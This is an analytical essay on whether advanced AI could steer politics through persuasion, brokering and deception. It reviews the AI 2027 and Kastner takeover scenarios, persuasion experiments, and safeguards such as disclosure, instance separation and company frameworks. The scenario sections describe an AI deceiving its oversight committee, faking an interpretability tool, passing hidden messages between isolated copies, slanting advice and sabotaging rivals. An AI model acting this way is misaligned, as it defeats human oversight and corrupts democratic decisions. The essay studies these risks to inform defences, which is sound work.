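*AI 2027* imagines much heavier reliance on an AI adviser. In the chapter "Superhuman Politicking", set in November 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, that starts using a model called Agent-5 internally. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory and secretly serve the goals of an earlier misaligned model. Agent-5 reads the company's messages and works out what evidence would alarm the committee that oversees it, then makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for inspecting AI reasoning, which gives correct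 answers in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

The committee is easy to convince because China is close behind and the members decided months earlier that things were probably fine. China's leader then offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating, but the president decides to keep racing. In this story the government acts against public opinion, so Agent-5 does not need to change it.

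By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk with Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. Agent-5 slants its advice and trades favours. It might tell one official that a certain senator is interested in a project and might support the official's plans if the official worked with her. It mostly obeys the rules, and would consider blackmail only if it were extremely sure it wouldn't be caught. Some copies run on separate, secure systems for classified work, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass on what they learn.

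In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This answers readers who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible, but it means the story depends on other conditions, which would make even a typical lobbyist very powerful. Officials must rely on one company's AI for hours a day, its copies must be able to share secrets across systems meant to keep them apart, and the monitoring must fail.

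### A chief executive with a loyal AI

Kastner's scenario uses the same fictional company, but the AI serves a person. In mid-2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will take over his company. He has access to a version of its AI that refuses no request and keeps no logs. He persuades a few compliant employees to give him access to the remaining systems, claiming he needs it for a secret investigation into spies. The AI then retrains OpenBrain's models to serve him while appearing to follow the company's published rules.

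The AI then exaggerates the risks of seizing more power to dissuade members of the oversight committee from trying. It helps persuade the government to merge all American AI projects into one, which removes the executive's rivals. It writes speeches for and advises every ambitious person who uses it, but does slightly better work for the executive and his allies, and sabotages his opponents at a few crucial moments. It also promotes favourable stories about him on social media. In 2028 a politician with close ties to the executive wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. The executive gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, until he is making the president's decisions.

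According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. It also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the head of that company wants power and is willing to take it. Members of the project estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that, if no AI takes over first, a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator. That estimate covers every way this could happen, including ways quite unlike the scenario.

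### Knowing what everyone wants

In the scenario, the AI is superhuman at politics. In Kastner's weaker version, it is only as good at politics as the best humans, so it relies more on knowing what everyone wants.

Such knowledge could be useful for arranging vote trades. If one legislator cares mostly about a bridge, another cares mostly about a hospital, and neither cares much about the other's project, both can gain by supporting each other's projects. A chamber of 100 legislators has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. A human lobbyist who knows 20 of the legislators well can consider only 190 of those pairs. An AI that knew what all 100 wanted could search every combination for deals that also advanced its own aim, and it would need only ordinary tact to propose them.

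This partly answers a commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario who saw no way for an AI to get from nudging large groups to making individual actors do distinct things, because a broker need not change what anyone wants. But legislators who are bargaining have reason to hide how much they would give up. Their parties may forbid a deal, and they must trust each other to keep it. Many would also object if an assistant passed on what they had told it in confidence, and a human lobbyist who did that would soon lose access to them.

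Another commenter objected that strong political forces already push many different people towards power, and guessed that subtle manipulation by an AI without vast political superiority could multiply the executive's odds of success by about ten at most. That would raise a chance of one in 1,000 to only about 1 per cent, but a chance of one in ten to about 53 per cent. Kastner's reply that the executive starts with power and prestige therefore matters, because the same AI might barely help an unknown candidate.

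The commenter also compared the AI with TikTok, and doubted that the app could ever have put a candidate friendly to China's government in power without its opponents noticing. The comparison is fair for the scenario's social media campaign but works less well for the private advice, because TikTok did not write senators' speeches or summarise their bills. The commenter accepted that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed, so only Kastner's weaker version remains in dispute, and there is no direct test of it.

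### What people would have to supply

Even a very well-informed AI would depend on people for much of what makes lobbying work, most clearly money. An AI can suggest who should receive a donation, but Sanders and Schneier expect that humans will have to supply it for the foreseeable future. A misaligned AI could use its developer's budget if it convinced managers that the spending served the company, as Agent-5 does when it offers to lobby for OpenBrain. It would not have to tell them its own purpose.

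The Los Angeles campaign shows that the people in such a chain need not know, or say, who is behind it. An unidentified client paid for the campaign, and a consultant ran it through a software company, which cited confidentiality agreements when journalists asked how the campaign had worked. If an AI had chosen the target and the message, the public record would look much the same. Disclosure laws could reveal the paying client but not who had advised that client.

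Personal relationships are harder for an AI to use. Officials listen to a former colleague partly because they have known her for years and partly because her reputation suffers if she misleads them. An AI could coach her before each meeting, and she might sincerely believe what she told them. It might also become a trusted confidant itself, as Agent-5 does, but only with officials who choose to rely on it. An AI is also limited in the favours it can do. It can offer research, drafting and introductions, but it cannot appoint an ambassador, endorse a candidate or vote for a bridge, so it must find someone who can and give that person a reason to do it.

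Organised opponents also react to what they notice. After the Los Angeles vote, environmental groups demanded an investigation, and journalists obtained the agency's records. In the pension example, trade unions and the finance ministry would have their own experts check any large change to the reform. They might overlook a small one, such as a definition that decides which jobs count towards early retirement. An AI advising the official who drafts that definition could influence it far more than it could influence the reform as a whole.

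Officials' own interests also limit the AI's influence. A minister who expects to lose her seat over a policy will not adopt it just because her AI assistant recommends it, however reliable the assistant has been. The AI would have to persuade her that she would keep her seat, or find a version of the policy that angry voters would accept. In both scenarios the AI mostly encourages people to do what they already want, such as beating China or trusting a committee's earlier judgement. That may be enough when officials are divided or undecided, but neither scenario shows the AI persuading someone with a strong interest in refusing.

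An AI model that many officials consult could also shift policy without offering money or favours, and without planning to. If civil servants in ten ministries ask the same model to summarise objections to their bills, and the model tends to list objections about cost before those about fairness, all ten ministers will read about cost first.

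## Limits on a far more capable system

The sixth premise of the strong claim is that no check stops the AI. Present-day systems face many checks, but some exist only because the systems are still clumsy. For example, if an AI fails to persuade an early retiree to support a reform because it misunderstood her question, a better one might succeed. But if she objects because the reform would cost her £3,000 a year, a better one may fail too.

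### How much a person can take in

People read about 240 words a minute. A typical conversation in the British experiments lasted 14 minutes, long enough for someone who did nothing but read to get through about 3,400 words. Today's AI can write that much in about ten seconds, so a faster one would gain nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that elite debaters tied with an AI slowed to roughly their own pace, so much of the AI's lead at full speed may come from the quantity of text. Greater capability can't raise that quantity much further, because people can't read much more in the same time.

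A far more capable system could still choose its arguments better. Suppose there are 30 good arguments for the pension reform, and only one would change a particular reader's mind. Today's AI may have to make most of them before it reaches the right one. A system that already knew the right one could start there and spend the remaining time answering her objections. But even a system that chose perfectly would be limited to the best argument available, and nobody knows how far perfect choice would raise the effect above today's 13 points.

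The ceiling probably also varies by subject. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found so much variation between studies that it recommends no longer asking simply whether AI or people persuade better. With other factors held constant, AI was more persuasive on health than on politics, but the analysis included few studies and may have fitted noise. But King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that AI was least effective on health across nine Google DeepMind studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India.

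The two results may differ because King's colleagues told the AI to manipulate people, for example by exploiting their fears, rather than to persuade them in any way it could. They also found that success in one domain did not predict success in another. If that remains true of later systems, an AI that could talk almost anyone into a bad investment might still be only ordinary at persuading people to support a pension reform. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that post-training and prompting offer far more room for improvement than size alone, so larger models would not necessarily approach the ceiling quickly.

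### Settled interests and earned trust

Some people may resist a better argument more strongly than a worse one. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggested that moderate, open-minded participants were easier to convince, while those with more extreme views could become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. They present this as an exploratory finding for others to test. A more capable AI might learn to recognise such people and leave them alone, but it would still not have their support.

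Material interests are harder for the AI to overcome than opinions. The AI could change the mind of the retiree who stands to lose £3,000 a year by lying about the cost, but she would discover the lie when her first reduced payment arrived. By then parliament would have passed the reform. Material interests therefore protect people better against lasting deception than against deception before a single vote.

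*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that officials who ignore a very useful AI do worse than those who listen to it. If so, the pressure to trust the AI would grow as it became more capable, which would help it influence people.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whichever side it argued for. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than others, perhaps because they had seen it make more mistakes or were more sceptical to begin with. Years of use may therefore not produce the trust that the argument depends on.

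A commenter on the LessWrong post made the more basic objection that technical advisers to governments already have their own agendas and often exaggerate threats from their own field. The commenter argued that these advisers are influential but not extremely persuasive, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless decision-makers could no longer understand the issues and had to defer to the AI.

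The post's author replied that a human adviser can influence few other decision-makers, and that politicians still mostly decide for themselves whether to believe him. An AI could stand between a politician and most of what she reads. The commenter accepted that the temptation to defer to such a system would be strong, but thought that calling this "persuasion" misidentified the problem.

A limit on how persuasive an AI's arguments can be does not limit how much people defer to it. A minister who lets an AI decide which amendments deserve her attention has less to read, and the AI may never have to argue for anything. A more capable AI makes this arrangement more attractive to her.

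### Whether superhuman political skill could come soon

The post considers an AI that outperforms people at every task they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The post argues that such a system would probably be at least as good at persuasion and decision-making as the best humans. Its abilities might be uneven, but it would be surprising if political skill arrived too late to affect how the technology developed.

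An AI may have trouble learning to influence voters because elections are years apart, which gives it little practice. By comparison, an AI that tests one idea an hour for speeding up a program gets 8,760 results a year. The AI could rehearse with simulated voters, but it would learn how the simulation behaves, and real voters may behave differently. But good human politicians learn from a handful of campaigns, so an AI that learned as efficiently might not need thousands. It could also study far more political history than any of them.

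Another reason for doubt is that even extraordinary political skill might have little effect. Recessions, wars and scandals affect elections, and a brilliant adviser cannot control when they happen. A lack of practice would only delay the skill, but this problem would remain once AI had it, so someone who expects superhuman political skill by 2030 could still doubt that it would let an AI steer a country.

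Predicting how a society will respond is also hard because the responses depend on one another. Suppose the plan for the pension reform relies on 20 reactions from unions, newspapers, ministers and the opposition. If the AI predicts each correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, that rises to 82 per cent. Greater capability would help a great deal, but some reactions may depend on chance events that even a far more capable AI could not foresee, such as a minister falling ill on the day of the vote.

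An AI in contact with millions of people wouldn't have to predict everything in advance. If it noticed that unions were reacting badly to its plan, for instance, it could change the plan the same day. This is probably the best use of pooled conversations for a system that is already almost as persuasive as it can be. But corrections take time, and the system would have little past data on unprecedented events. For example, if people discovered that their assistants had been lobbying them about pensions, nobody could be confident about what they would do next.

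An operator might also lose control of its own agents. In the preprint of their paper on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues warn that large groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. More capable agents might coordinate more reliably, or they might fail in more ways.

### Rival AIs and human critics

Another AI might expose a false claim, but only if it has access to the claim. A company's assistant can check a public speech, but it normally can't access what a rival's assistant told a minister in private. The LessWrong post therefore recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies and report them to people. A ministry could do this by having one company's model review every briefing that another company's model writes.

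The second model must also be able to find the problem. Suppose five models each have a 20 per cent chance of spotting a false claim. If those chances are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one model will spot it. If the models all miss the same claims, the chance stays at 20 per cent. *IssueBench* found very similar political biases across models, so models from five companies may provide much less than five independent checks.

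A weaker model could still expose a clause invented by a far more capable system by checking the law. It would have more trouble with a briefing that contained only true statements, because it would have to work out which important facts were missing. A system far ahead of all others could exploit this by avoiding claims that anyone could easily check.

Rivals might also choose not to report what they find. The post's author thinks AIs with different goals might still collude, but leaves open how likely that is. An agreement to stay silent would be hard to enforce, since either AI could gain its users' trust by exposing the other. But if both wanted weaker human oversight, each might gain more by keeping quiet.

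A critic that speaks up helps only if people listen to it. According to the post, a person who sees two AIs disagree might start to distrust both, choose a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. People shifted their opinions more after talking with a chatbot that opposed them than after talking with either of two other kinds, though a shift towards the critic is good only if the critic is right. The study also notes that people often find chatbots less judgmental than other people, which may make disagreement easier to accept.

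Human critics have already caught some AI fabrications. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because of AI-generated evidence of an earlier visit by their team that never happened. The local police chief later resigned. Anyone could check the claim against public match records, but the ban had already taken effect. Critics would have much less evidence for checking a private warning that an aide is disloyal.

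### Misleading people with true facts

An AI would be less able to deceive the public if false claims were less persuasive than true ones. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

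The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
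|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Without the accuracy instruction, arguing for the truth gave the AI no consistent advantage on average, though it did seem to help produce large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

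The instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. Part of the reduction arose because, in about 15 per cent of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. GPT-5.2, also tested in the fourth experiment, usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, even without the accuracy instruction, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

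A developer can therefore make its model much worse at promoting falsehoods, but a more capable system could probably increase the effect that remains. Even the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. The AI could choose suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explained them. Of the three newer models in the table, the one that lied least also raised belief most, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

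Most of these theories were false, so a model that kept to the facts sometimes ended up not promoting them. An accuracy rule is less useful in ordinary politics. A pension reform, for example, has true and relevant facts on both sides, so a capable AI could obey the rule in every sentence and still leave a retiree with a mistaken idea of how the reform would affect her.

After conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversations. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

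These were nearly ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, it addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and the deceiver itself admitted the deception. A voter who heard a false claim in a private chat might never see a correction, because no journalist could write one without knowing what the AI had said.

The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not clearly above zero. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat in public, which might give AIs arguing against conspiracy theories an advantage over AIs promoting them. A more capable AI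 would not automatically remove this limit, because it comes from people's concern for their reputations. The limit would matter less in a secret ballot, where nobody has to defend their choice.

### Telling people the motive

Many proposed rules would require labels on AI-generated messages. According to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, a study in *PNAS Nexus* showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as importing medicines. Some were told that an expert AI had written the argument, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The study's preprint, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), reports that the arguments shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average and that the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6 per cent of those who saw one believed it.

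*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several earlier experiments in which people rated messages or their sources lower when they thought an AI was responsible. But someone can rate an argument lower and still change her mind because of it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group received no disclosure and moved by 12.6 points. A second group saw a prominent notice that they were dealing with AI and moved by 13.1 points. A third group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. This group moved by 6.3 points.

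The notice may have failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had. But this cannot explain the PNAS Nexus result, where readers could not easily tell who had written a message and believed the label. A better explanation for both results is that knowing an author's motive helps people judge whether an argument is one-sided much more than knowing who the author is.

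Suppose six in ten facts about a good reform are favourable, but only four in ten about a bad one. If a neutral source picks ten facts at random and all ten are favourable, the odds that the reform is good rise by a factor of (0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the source would have presented ten favourable facts in either case, the odds should not change. The reader can tell which kind of source she is dealing with if she knows its motive, but not if she knows only that it is an AI.

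People may not need to know an AI's particular motive to be less swayed by it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of 3,208 Americans before a political conversation that AI can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. This short warning reduced the change in people's views by about half, or by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the experiment. Telling people which side the AI would take as well made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so it did not simply turn them against the technology.

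The warning may have removed more than the estimated half of the AI's persuasive effect. The AI usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nothing persuades them. If this explains some of the measured change, the AI persuaded people less than it appeared to, and the warning removed a larger share of that effect. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

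A more capable AI could weaken this protection by finding arguments that convince even people who know its motive. The AI tested already had about half its usual effect on people who had read its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that familiarity could also weaken the protection. Someone who sees the same warning above every conversation for three years may stop reading it, particularly if the assistant has given good advice throughout.

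Disclosure can also hurt honest campaigns. In the British study, people who knew the motive considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction. Campaigns therefore have a reason to hide their instructions, so a rule that relied on them to report their own motives would need inspectors who could verify the reports.

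### Keeping instances apart

The LessWrong post recommends making it hard for an AI to coordinate across its instances, for example by avoiding large shared memories across a government. In the pension example, the instance advising the official would then have no access to what early retirees had said that morning. It could still give slanted advice, but couldn't adjust it to fit a plan that changed during the day.

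Strict separation is difficult because a useful message can be very short. If all the instances have the same list of 1,000 arguments, one instance needs to send only a three-digit number to tell the others which argument works. It could hide the number in a budget table or a file name. According to the post, instances could coordinate through shared documents, and a more capable system would probably find channels that its developer had not considered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which the company's strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

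Separation also makes an assistant less useful, because a civil servant may want it to remember how another department solved the same problem last year. Separation does not correct a slant in the model's weights either. A government could reduce that risk by buying different models for different ministries, if the models did not share the slant.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Social media companies look for coordinated accounts by searching for similarities that would be unlikely among independent users, such as identical posts in the same minute. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI accounts can avoid this by varying their language, pictures and posting times. They propose searching continuously for less obvious patterns, such as many accounts changing their position on a subject together.

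Even a good detector can wrongly flag many real users. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 1 per cent of which belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the swarm and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real users will flag 90,000 fake accounts and 99,000 real ones. If a more capable swarm reduces the detection rate to 50 per cent, about two-thirds of the flagged accounts will belong to real people, so the platform could hardly delete every account it flags.

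A swarm can't remove every trace, because its accounts must eventually support the same goal. But real supporters of the pension reform also share a goal, so a more capable swarm could look increasingly like a genuine movement. The best remaining evidence might then be outside the posts, in payments, computer records or the testimony of someone involved.

Requiring people to prove they are human would make fake accounts more expensive. Schroeder and colleagues caution that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that operators can hijack verified accounts. They prioritize regulating the companies that sell fake engagement and influence campaigns. They also propose a UN-backed international observatory to collect evidence from platforms and publish confirmed cases. None of these measures would detect an assistant that slanted its answers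 in private conversations.

### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. It applies when the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI that made up a clinic closure to win a vote could fall under the ban, though an authority would have to prove the effect on decisions and the harm. The ban would be much harder to apply to an AI that gave people a one-sided selection of true facts.

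Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this disclosure alone does little to reduce the AI's influence. The researchers see a separate EU regulation on political advertising as a better model. It requires advertisers to label political advertisements, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data, explain how they chose the audience. That regulation does not cover chatbots, so the researchers suggest adding a duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose and instructions.

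Developers of the most capable AI models can voluntarily sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

### What AI companies have promised

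OpenAI once had a threshold that closely matched the strong claim. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, OpenAI would rate a model "Critical" for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside that framework, through its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

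In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but argued that OpenAI was still responsible too. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and the EU code. The framework lists harmful manipulation among four main risks and includes election interference in its definition. It sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI prefers to rely on measures such as monitoring after release rather than tests beforehand.

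Monitoring can catch a customer who uses a model to run fake accounts, but it is less reassuring against the model itself. The same framework's section on loss of control describes a future tier at which monitoring could no longer reliably detect whether a model was evading human control. Monitoring might not reliably detect covert political influence at that tier either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to revise its rules, so its approach may change.

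OpenAI also revised its guidelines for model behaviour in October 2026. The guidelines now list honesty and human agency among five core values and say models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the guidelines.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does have a threshold for manipulation, though it too is exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company bases its tests partly on the nine studies that King describes, and has run the tests on Gemini 3 Pro. A model that reaches the threshold needs a detailed safety argument before public release.

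Google DeepMind recommends a lower level of security against theft of such a model's weights than for models that could fully automate AI research. One of its reasons is that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. That is plausible for a system that persuades somewhat better than people do, but less so for one that could influence the journalists, officials and voters who make up those defences. The company also says its security recommendations will work only if the whole industry adopts them. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

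### Who would have to enforce the limits

Some of these protections depend on the company that built the AI, while others would work without its help.

| Protection | Who would have to act | Does it need a cooperative developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | Developer or operator | Yes |
| Disclosure of motive | Operator, with inspectors to check | Yes, unless inspectors can demand the instructions |
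| General warnings | Schools, broadcasters, election authorities | No |
| Rival AIs as critics | Institutions that use several models | Only the rival's developer |
| Separate memories | Developer, or large customers through contracts | Mostly |
| Detection of fake accounts | Social media companies | No |
| Legal ban on manipulation | National authorities and courts | No, but they need its records |
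| Company thresholds | Developer | Yes |

If a misaligned AI were acting for itself, its developer would still want the accuracy rule and the barriers between instances to work, but greater capability would help the AI get round them. An outside campaign that rents a model is easier to limit, because the developer can monitor it and close its account. But if the campaign runs a model on its own computers, it can remove the safeguards, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o through further training.

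When the developer itself directs the influence, every protection that needs its cooperation can fail even if the AI becomes no more capable. The other protections work only if someone outside the company suspects something is wrong, and a court order is of little use if the company kept no logs. Google DeepMind's framework requires its safety review for manipulation only before a model is released outside the company. For misuse by insiders, the company considers existing controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. In Kastner's scenario, the insider is the chief executive, who can overrule the people in charge of those controls.
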